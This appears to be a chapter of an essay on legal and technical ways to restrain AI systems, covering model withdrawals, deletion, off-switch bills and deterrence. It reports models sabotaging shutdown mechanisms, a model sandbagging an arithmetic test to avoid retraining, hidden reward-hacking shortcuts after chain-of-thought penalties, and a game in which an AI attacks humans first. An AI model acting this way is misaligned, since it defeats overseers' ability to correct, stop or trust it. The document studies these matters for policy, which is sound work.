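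Restraint still needs a good reason, because other people lose something by it. When a government blocks a model, the developer loses income, and a firm that built its product on the model may have to close. A hospital that uses the model to check scans may miss tumours while it looks for a replacement. If the system is a moral patient, it may lose something too, though nobody knows what. So most of the limits on confining blameless people also make sense for AI, such as requiring evidence of danger, using the mildest measure that works and reviewing the decision regularly. But with AI these limits mainly protect owners and users, who mostly lose money, so stopping a model can require less evidence than locking up a person.

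### Five kinds of restraint

| Restraint | Example | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying release | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request | Refusing someone a licence to keep a lion |
| Limiting access | Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms | A muzzle and lead |
| Withdrawing | Anthropic took Fable 5 away from all its users in June 2026 | Ordering an owner to keep a dog at home |
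| Pausing | A developer stops running a model but stores its weights | Quarantine |
| Deleting | A US regulator ordered a photo company to delete its face-recognition models | Destroying a dangerous dog |

Refusing release and withdrawing a model both leave the developer free to run it internally. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so a ban on its release would not have prevented it. Limiting access keeps more of a model's benefits than the other measures do, but it works only if the limits hold.

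Deletion is often the least useful measure, although it sounds like the safest. The photo company Everalbum had trained its models on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the models and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that an outsider cannot easily check such a statement, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. Deletion works only if somebody finds every copy, which is hopeless once the weights are public.

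If the developer has the only copy of a model, locking it away protects the public almost as well as deleting it, and the developer can restore the model if the decision was a mistake. Keeping the model also preserves evidence. Researchers still had Mythos 5, and without it they could not have rebuilt the test in which it attacked real people. The best argument for deletion is that someone could steal the stored weights, which might justify deleting a model too dangerous to guard.

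### Why a system may resist being stopped

Switching off a system that pursues a goal will usually stop it from reaching that goal. If training has rewarded a system only for finishing tasks, an off-switch is an obstacle like any other, even if the system does not fear death or value its own existence.

Perez describes experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that should take priority over a user's requests, most models became more likely to resist shutdown.

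These were artificial situations, and models often suspect a test. In another study, with more realistic and harmless tasks, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown about 16 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates for any motive studied. The experiments show that models can resist shutdown and that telling them to accept it is not enough to prevent this, but they provide little evidence of how common resistance is in ordinary use.

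More practically, Perez argues that a model can't do anything by itself. When it "sends" an email, it produces a request, and ordinary software with access to an email account carries it out. Someone can therefore stop an agent by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces in response. This fails if the agent can get access some other way, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

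Other agents stop too easily. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Vandals could abuse an off-switch that anyone can press, so the system must be able to check who is giving the order.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters put out a fire in its locomotive and shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI agent that manages a power grid or a patient's drugs may likewise need to hand over its work before anyone switches it off.

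### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

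The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. It presented the order as an export control, which restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. According to Perez, it did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose any specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". It then trained a new filter to stop the bypass, and access returned in stages, with a worldwide release on July 1.

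The outcome was fairly sensible, since a pause of less than three weeks led to a repair and a gradual return. American aviation regulators did something similar in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. They let each aircraft fly again once it had received specified repairs. But they acted under a statute written for such emergencies, published the order and had two crashes as evidence.

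The June order was also a poor fit for the danger, because it would have cut off access for a French nurse but not for an American criminal. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same abilities, withdrawing only Anthropic's models achieved little. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right, because they have not seen the government's evidence. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 that month had even less legal basis. OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

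### *The Law of Stop*

Perez thinks stopping AI is at least as much a legal problem as an engineering one, though talk of a "kill switch" makes it sound like an engineering problem. Any rule about stopping a machine must settle four questions: what can physically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. All four are easy to answer for a station escalator, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the red button. Even so, when a man became trapped in one near Boston in February 2026, people walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

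Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's software, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies may control these, and interrupting the agent at one of them may not stop it completely. If the developer cuts off the model, payments that the agent has already ordered may still go through. If a customer blocks one tool, the agent may find another. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything, and that none covered the servers, chips or power supply.

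Perez therefore proposes requiring every company in the chain to maintain a way to stop the agent at its own point, and that the companies agree on a joint plan before the agent starts work. An agency could order companies such as cloud providers to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, disrupt other users as little as possible and specify what must happen before the agent can restart. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could get a prompt review. Since some stops will fail, Perez would also require a manual control on any physical equipment an agent runs, and a minimum level of service from hospitals, banks and utilities when their AI is off.

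Courts can also stop an activity by issuing an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. Perez finds that courts mostly act after harm has happened and often depend on the defendant to carry out the order. When an American judge ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed customers an off-putting warning. The judge held the company in contempt. An AI developer ordered to restrict its own model could comply just as half-heartedly, and this would be harder to spot.

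Perez's main evidence that the law is the weak point comes from a database of AI incidents. Two AI models from rival companies classified 1,400 of the incidents under his supervision. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and in 972 of those, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 were stopped, only 32 of them by automatic technical cut-offs. In another 632 cases, a means of stopping the system was possible but did not exist, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority rather than technology.

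The study gives weaker support for new powers over AI agents than it seems to. The database collects things that went wrong, so it misses most of the occasions when somebody stopped a system in time. The two models agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. The classification rules also counted deepfakes spread on online platforms as a legal gap, which raised the total number of legal gaps. For physical harm and for AI agents, the gap was usually technical. Perez acknowledges all of this. For agents, the study better supports requiring companies to build ways to stop them than giving officials the power to order a stop.

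The proposed emergency order can also work only if somebody knows whom to send it to. During the July attack on Hugging Face, nobody knew, so no agency could have ordered the right company to act. Perez's proposals would therefore work much better if each agent had a traceable owner.

The June withdrawal is probably the strongest argument for a statute. The government was willing to stop a model without a statute, so if the law doesn't give it a clear power to do so, it may improvise that power.

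### *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, and several others have warned that giving AI systems rights could make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that it would not. They do not think today's language models deserve rights, and they do not recommend building systems that would. Their question is what American law should do if such systems exist anyway. Their argument goes roughly like this:

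1. An AI system with the rights of a natural person would have a right to go on existing.
2. Deleting it would violate that right.
3. Suspending it would not, as long as somebody preserved its weights and its current state, including its memories. Suspension would limit only its liberty.
4. The law already limits people's liberty to protect others, through quarantine, civil commitment and detention before trial, as long as it follows a fair procedure.
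5. So the law could require every AI person to have an off-switch.

The procedure would borrow from quarantine and psychiatric commitment. A trusted monitoring AI, without rights of its own, would suspend a system that showed published signs of danger. AI persons would also promise to report their own dangerous tendencies. A board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restart a suspended system. Since the system could not attend its own hearing, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board would review the case regularly, and the government might have to show each time that no new training method could solve the problem. Retraining would take the place of psychiatric treatment. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for serious harm, under the same standards as the death penalty.

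American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Alexander and Simon also rely on, to decide how much procedure is fair. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would help, and what the government needs. A reversible pause reduces the potential loss, but mistakes are likely because current AI evaluations are weak. This suggests pausing the system quickly and holding a proper hearing soon afterwards.

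The biggest difficulty for Alexander and Simon's argument is that the AI persons they describe would probably be moral agents. They suggest that a system might qualify as a person only if it can reason about morality, keep promises and reliably act on moral principles. Such a system could choose not to do harm, so the argument from autonomy applies to it again, and neither civil commitment nor quarantine is a good model for restraining it. The closest human case is a sane defendant awaiting trial, like Anthony Salerno. Alexander and Simon say that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their scheme. They can reply that an unconscious pause is much milder than jail, so it needs less justification.

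Conversely, a system with no capacity for morality probably would not count as a person, so the state could switch it off without a hearing. The scheme would therefore give the most protection to the systems that are least likely to need stopping.

Two of the claims about suspension are also too strong. Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system poses no risk to others, which is true only while nobody steals the weights and restarts it. They also compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say that the system gives up no future opportunities, but a system that wakes after twenty years may find its projects obsolete and the people it knew dead. They accept that permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, which is why they put so much weight on regular review.

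They also hope that guaranteeing a system's survival would make it less likely to resist being stopped. This may be true of a system that cares about its own existence. But a system that wants to finish a task by Friday gains nothing from being restarted on Monday, and retraining might change what it wants.

The distinction between suspending and deleting an AI system is useful even if AI systems have no rights. If there is a fair chance that a system is a moral patient, storing its weights is a cheap way to avoid doing something irreversible to it. Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, partly for this reason. Storing a model also requires none of the food, exercise or veterinary care that a seized XL Bully needs.

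### Existing and proposed powers

The EU AI Act contains the clearest existing powers to stop an AI system before it does harm. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a high-risk system from the market if it threatens health, safety or basic rights, even when it complies with the Act. This power, like strict liability for tigers, depends on the danger and not on anyone's fault. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. High-risk systems must also have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use it.

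In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off users, block a particular kind of use and shut the system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, as long as the order was proportionate. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting the system.

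Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In effect, the developer would have to show that its model is safe enough, instead of the government having to show that it is dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on Terry Foucha, who had to prove he was harmless to get out of a hospital, was unfair, but putting it on the makers of new drugs is normal. Good test results may show only that a model recognised the test, so a regulator that demanded real proof of safety might never approve anything.

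Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would make blocking a model much harder. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report such dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the catastrophe would have to be imminent.

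| Power | Trigger | What the decision-maker needs | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | A way round a model's safeguards | No published standard | Commerce Department | No published procedure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A need to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | EU courts |
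| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already happened | A proportionate response | Secretary of Homeland Security | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of a very large harm | Evidence that persuades a judge | Federal judge | Ordinary appeal |

The Kill Switch Act is the closest to the old rule about dogs, because it lets the government act only after something has gone wrong. Waiting may be acceptable if the first incident is small. Anthropic's draft allows earlier action in principle, and it would probably have made the Commerce Department go to court in June instead of issuing an order. The demand for an independent decision is reasonable, even though a company could be expected to want one.

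### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). No legislature has done this. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the suit challenges five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves.

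Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* consists of the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings concern the technology in general and do not show that any particular model is about to hurt someone or that building it breaks the law. The plaintiffs would normally have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, and private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The companies had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the suit the day after it was filed.

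A similar problem arose after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued another order with much the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

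The nonprofits have a better argument for treating all the companies alike than the government had for treating all rigs alike in 2010. Rigs differ in design and maintenance, but none of the AI companies knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. An order covering all five would also stop them racing one another, a race that no company can end alone. But it would not bind developers in China, and a judge would have to decide which models count as new, how long the freeze should last and what would end it. Those are mostly questions for a legislature, and the suit may be most likely to do good by making Congress answer them.

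### Too much power, or too late

A government that can stop a model on weak evidence can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, help a rival or suppress a model that gives unwelcome answers. Secrecy makes such abuse hard to detect. Nobody outside the government can tell from the June order whether officials had good evidence, panicked or had some other motive. The threat alone may make companies obey, as OpenAI's delay suggests. Requiring the government to publish its reasons, with a secret annex for dangerous details, would deal with part of this problem, as would a quick hearing before a judge.

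Requiring the harm to be imminent also limits abuse, but it can rule out interventions that are well worth making. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm over the next year, and a three-week withdrawal costing $50 million would fix the problem. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of the withdrawal. But if the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of disaster on any given day is only about 1 in 18,000. The harm would not look imminent until it was too late to prevent. Officials would also have very little time to act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, less than the 72 hours that Anthropic's draft would give evaluators to report a danger.

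Waiting until harm is imminent makes more sense with people, because it gives them every chance to change their minds. That reason does not apply when the dangerous thing is not a moral agent. The other reason for waiting is that imminent dangers are easier to prove than distant ones, and a court can deal with that by demanding good evidence of the risk. But it should not demand proof that the harm is more likely than not. If a model had a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, that standard would allow its release even though the expected toll was 100 deaths.

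It is harder to settle whether the state should compensate people when it stops an AI system. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered a landowner to cut down his cedar trees because they carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state did not owe him the value of the living trees. A developer whose model endangers strangers has an even weaker claim than the landowner, because it made the model. Its customers have a stronger claim than the developer because they did nothing to create the danger. Compensating all of them would be expensive, but the state could at least help those who provide essential services, and compensate everyone if it turns out to have had no real evidence of danger.

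Officials need different powers for the two dangers. They should be able to order a short pause quickly, on limited evidence, but should have to convince a judge for a longer one. A three-week limit would have given Anthropic just enough time in June to build its new filter.

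## Can a system that cannot be blamed be deterred?

Pausing or deleting a dangerous model works only if somebody spots the danger in time. It would help if the system held back on its own because it would otherwise lose something. Penalties can do more than assign blame, so a system that cannot be blamed might still be deterred, though people often assume otherwise.

A penalty can condemn an act, as when a judge sends a burglar to prison, but this makes sense only if the burglar could have understood the reasons against burglary. A penalty can also train. A dog that hears a sharp "no" whenever it jumps on the table will usually stop, although it has no idea that it did anything wrong. Finally, a penalty can deter by threat, before anyone has suffered it, as when a company reads about the fine for dumping waste and decides not to dump any.

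Neither training nor threats require a moral agent. Training does require some kind of memory, so that the penalty changes later behaviour. A dog remembers, and a developer can adjust a model's weights, but a user who scolds a chatbot usually changes nothing beyond that conversation. When a model is trained, the penalty is just a low score, so Sparrow's objection that punishing a machine is useless because it cannot suffer does not apply.

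Training can also teach the wrong lesson. *How to Count AIs* compares it to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn not to urinate in the living room but still think the bedroom is allowed.

A threat requires foresight and something to lose. Let *g* be what an agent gains from a forbidden act, measured by its own goal, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *L* what the penalty would take away. Let *q* be the chance that the agent would lose the same thing anyway, whatever it did. The threat deters the agent only if

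*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *g*.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 from a break-in, has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, and would lose 100 if it were shut down as punishment. The expected penalty is 20, which exceeds the gain, so the agent has reason to hold back. If it already expects a 90 percent chance of shutdown however it behaves, the break-in adds only 2 to its expected loss, and the threat no longer deters it.

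There is some evidence that threats can influence AI systems. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and let them read that a score above 50 percent would lead to retraining that removed their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, but it changed its behaviour to avoid a loss. However, it did so by cheating its testers, which is a reason to be wary of using threats.

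### The trials of animals

In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, condemned a sow that had killed a baby. According to E. P. Evans's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906), the executioner dressed her in human clothes, maimed her head and forelegs to match the child's injuries, and hanged her in the square. In 1457 a court at Savigny hanged a sow for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court spared them because nobody could prove they had taken part.

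The trials could not deter animals, since the sow was dead and no other pig could learn from her sentence. In about 1283 the French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir called such executions wasted justice, because animals do not know good from evil and cannot understand that they are being punished for a crime.

Killing the sow stopped her from killing again, but a farmer could have done that without a trial. The formalities probably served the people watching. In one account retold by the historian Michel Pastoureau, officials at Falaise made the sow's owner attend to shame him, and made the child's father attend to punish him for failing to watch the baby. A solemn hearing may also have reassured a frightened village that its laws still held. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* mentions another reason, that medieval Europeans sometimes thought harmful animals and objects contained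 evil spirits.

Church courts also tried rats and insects for eating crops, and threatened them with expulsion from the Church. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Vermin Trials* (2013) that this encouraged farmers to pay their tithes by strengthening their belief in the Church's curses. His explanation is hard to confirm because court records seldom reveal why anyone held a trial. But even if Leeson is wrong about tithes, the trials mattered because of their effect on people.

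A public deletion of an AI model could work in a similar way. Christina Mulligan suggests in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) that victims might get some satisfaction from punishing the robot that hurt them, which would ease Danaher's retribution gap. But that satisfaction would mean little if the developer had been about to retire the model anyway, and it might distract people from asking what the developer did wrong.

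### Putting AI on trial

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three ways to apply criminal law to AI, which the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy set out in 2010. In one, a court treats the AI as an innocent agent, like a dog ordered to attack, and convicts the programmer or user who gave the order. In another, the court convicts programmers or users if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In the third, which is the most controversial, the court convicts the AI itself.

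An AI is easiest to convict of offences that require no guilty state of mind, such as speeding, so a court could in theory convict the program driving a car. Kingston notes that this leaves open who or what would be punished. Hallevy's suggestions included deletion in place of the death penalty, and a period out of use in place of prison. A year out of use does little to hinder a program whose goal does not depend on time, though it may cost the owner a lot of money. These penalties work by restraining the machine or imposing a financial loss on its owner, so a conviction seems to add little.

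Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the idea more seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on cases where an AI does what would be a crime for a person, but no human is criminally to blame. They argue that the lack of a guilty mind doesn't necessarily rule out punishment, since courts already attribute intentions to companies. They also think a conviction could condemn the wrong on the victim's behalf and make developers more careful. But they conclude that punishing AI would require large changes to criminal law, and that smaller changes could bring most of the benefits, such as naming in advance a person who must answer for each system. That seems right, because the law can directly reach the people a conviction might deter.

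Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), consider what courts could usefully order after a robot does harm. They compare robots to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what breaking it will cost him. If designers built expected damages into a robot's calculations, it would obey the law exactly when obeying was cheaper than breaking it. Courts would have to set damages accurately, because the robot would have no shame or habit to restrain it if they were too low. Today's language models are harder to deter this way, because they have no line of code where a developer could enter the expected damages.

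Lemley and Casey also describe a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the centre. The drone learned to fly out of the circle, because this got it to the centre. The shutdown the engineers intended as a correction had become a reward. Whether something counts as a penalty depends on the system's goal, and nobody knows precisely what a large model's goal is.

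### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threats will not deter advanced AI under present law because the AI has nothing left to lose. Their argument concerns future systems that are at least as capable as people at most work and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. An owner would want to shut down or retrain such a system even if it behaved well, so *q* in the formula above is close to 1 and almost no penalty adds any deterrence.

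They model the result as a game in which each side can try to disable the other for good or leave it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

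A right not to be deleted could keep the peace between humans and an AI, but that peace would be fragile. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with such a right, humans still put the AI to work for their own ends, which leaves it with 1,500. It obeys because fighting would leave it with only 1,000. If the same working life were worth 900 to the AI, it would fight. The AI would also have to trust humans to respect its right even if violating it became profitable.

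Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might sell a new cancer drug in return for computing power to use for its own goal. Suppose such trade is worth 100 a year to each side, with a 4 percent chance each year that it ends. Its expected total value is 100 / 0.04 = 2,500, which raises the value of lasting peace to each side from 3,000 to 5,500, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack. A court could also fine an AI that owned property.

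Trade does not remove the danger in this simple version of the game. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking first, so each side also has to believe that the other will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still happen in many ways, and that some of their results are sensitive to the payoffs they assume. An attack might be worth far more than 5,000 to a system that could seize everything at little risk.

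The biggest worry is that an AI could use any property that a fine could take away. With money and computing power, a badly behaved system could hire people, run more copies of itself and pay for lawyers. Giving property to a system that nobody can yet control, in the hope of controlling it through fines, would be a considerable gamble. The proposal makes more sense for systems that people have already failed to keep under control.

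### Companies behind the machine, empty pockets and copies

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that companies could hide behind such "synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist to sue the car, which would be an "empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

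Besides handing over a slave who had done harm, a Roman owner could let a slave manage a fund, called a *peculium*, and trade with it. People who dealt with the slave could usually claim from the owner only up to the value of the fund. Some modern writers see the *peculium* as a model for AI. It would give an agent assets without making it a person, but it would also cap what the owner could lose.

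Chesterman would rather strengthen the duties of the people behind AI and make them set money aside for possible harm. This is a good answer to proposals that would replace human liability, but a weaker one to proposals that would add to it. *How to Count AIs* imagines a shop worker who goes on a murderous rampage in a legal system that can punish only the shop. The shop should sometimes pay, but the worker knows about the plan and can most easily drop it. As AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, their owners may be in a position similar to the shop's.

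The law would then have to make sure that the penalty reached the right agent, which is hard when agents can copy themselves. If a thousand copies share a goal and a court fines one, the other 999 can carry on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents at Hugging Face risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Threatening one such agent might achieve very little.

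*How to Count AIs* proposes a new type of company to solve this problem. Humans would own it, but AI systems would run it, and it would hold the money and computing power they needed. It could act only with a secure digital certificate. Since any AI with the certificate could spend the company's assets, those in charge would have good reason to share it only with systems that had the same goal. A fine would then reduce what the whole group could do, whichever copy had misbehaved.

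This deals with copies better than fining one agent would, but it depends on the group needing its assets later. A judgment next year would not deter an agent whose goal is to finish one task this afternoon. The managers might also keep too little money in the company to pay a judgment. Regulators could require minimum assets or insurance, as they do for other dangerous businesses, but then much of the pressure would again come from insurers and human owners. For present systems, it is simpler to make the developer pay and let the developer retrain the model.

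### When a penalty teaches concealment

An accident at Google shows how retraining can go wrong. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the job properly. In one run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

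Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its answers that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

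If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have missed the overall increase and thought the training very successful.

The penalty on the reasoning probably made the model mention shortcuts less often. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. So the result does not show that penalising shortcuts themselves teaches a model to hide them. It also does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which may have increased because they earned high scores.

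It also does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Training made certain words less likely, which could happen without any plan to hide. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so other companies' models might react differently.

But Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its scoring process in about 8 percent of training episodes. This was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood Research argues that such exposure makes the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to whether the model intends to misbehave.

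A system that does foresee penalties can hide deliberately. In the earlier example, the agent faced a 20 percent chance of getting caught and a penalty of 100, so it did not attempt the break-in. If staying silent cut that chance to 4 percent, the expected penalty would fall from 20 to 4, and the break-in would be worth the risk again. The penalty would have to rise to more than 250 to restore the deterrent, and a larger penalty would also give the agent more reason to hide. It would be better to catch the agent by means it cannot influence, such as records on the servers it tries to enter.

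Courts could create the same problem indirectly. LASST's lawsuit over Hugging Face quotes the agents' reasoning as evidence against OpenAI. This evidence is good and fair to use, but if such passages regularly cost developers money, some may be tempted to train their models to write reasoning that looks harmless. A legal duty to preserve models' reasoning would not prevent this, so the law would also need to stop developers from training models this way.
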